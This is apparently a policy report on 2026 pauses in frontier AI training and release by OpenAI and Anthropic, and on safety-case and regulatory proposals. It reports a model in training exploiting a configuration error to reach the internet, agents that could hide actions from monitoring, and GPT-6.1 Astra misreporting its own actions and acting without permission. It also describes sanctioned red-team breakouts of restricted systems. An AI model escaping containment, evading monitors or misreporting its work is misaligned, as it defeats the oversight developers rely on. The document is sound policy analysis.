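Developers have voluntarily tried limiting training and release. After the July attack, OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models on its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also held back its largest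 planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic also said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks, so Anthropic could pause the riskier ones without stopping all training.

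OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. They succeeded by exploiting flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool widely used on the web. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

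The pause had practical results, but outsiders had little part in ending it. OpenAI announced that training had resumed only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

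Federal guidance also leaves the decision to companies. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions. Under these practices, a company should start or resume training only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They recommend outside auditors but give them no veto.

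In late September OpenAI also acted at the release stage, cancelling its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers never got the faulty version, which is what a release check should achieve. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and a company has commercial reasons not to sell a model that ignores its users' instructions. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hold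 back a dangerous model that customers liked.

Anthropic's latest delay came before any new accident. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that the company will extend it if safety work falls short. Anthropic has moved staff to safety and security teams. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

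METR recently estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about three months at last year's pace. The six-week delay is similar in length to the two to six weeks of capacity growth that the state construction pauses might remove by the end of 2029. It takes effect immediately but applies to only one company.

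Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster. This is some evidence against the claim that companies with huge investments cannot afford to slow down, though a year's delay while rivals kept training would be a much harder test.

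### From voluntary pauses to safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of nuclear plants already have to write safety cases. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, rather than just list the tests a model has passed.

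For a training run, the argument might be that a model is unlikely to try to escape, could not get out if it tried, and that staff would notice and stop it in time. OpenAI's guidelines roughly follow this pattern. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, their main recommendations are that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, test the barriers with versions of the model taken from the run itself, keep records that agents cannot alter, and have an alarm that pauses the run automatically. The guidelines do not cover internal use or release, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews between those stages too.

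OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Mowshowitz doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks full implementation would be a great improvement. Requiring safety cases as rigorous as those for nuclear power would stop frontier training for a long time, but the requirement would only add paperwork if regulators accepted whatever developers wrote.

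OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would make all leading developers meet this burden of proof at shared capability thresholds. The company cited the competitive cost of pausing alone, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). For the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor its model. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

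perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If it gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Measuring perplexity would detect improvements from pretraining that a limit on calculations misses, such as those from better algorithms. But Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published its models' scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the thresholds. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body in early 2027.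 It could agree on a common test but would have no legal power over a company that ignored the result.

Amodei wants Congress to supply that power. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it by law. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and authorities could block a release, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. Anthropic has begun observing its own waiting period of only 14 days, but Amodei thinks it could do more if its rivals had to do the same.
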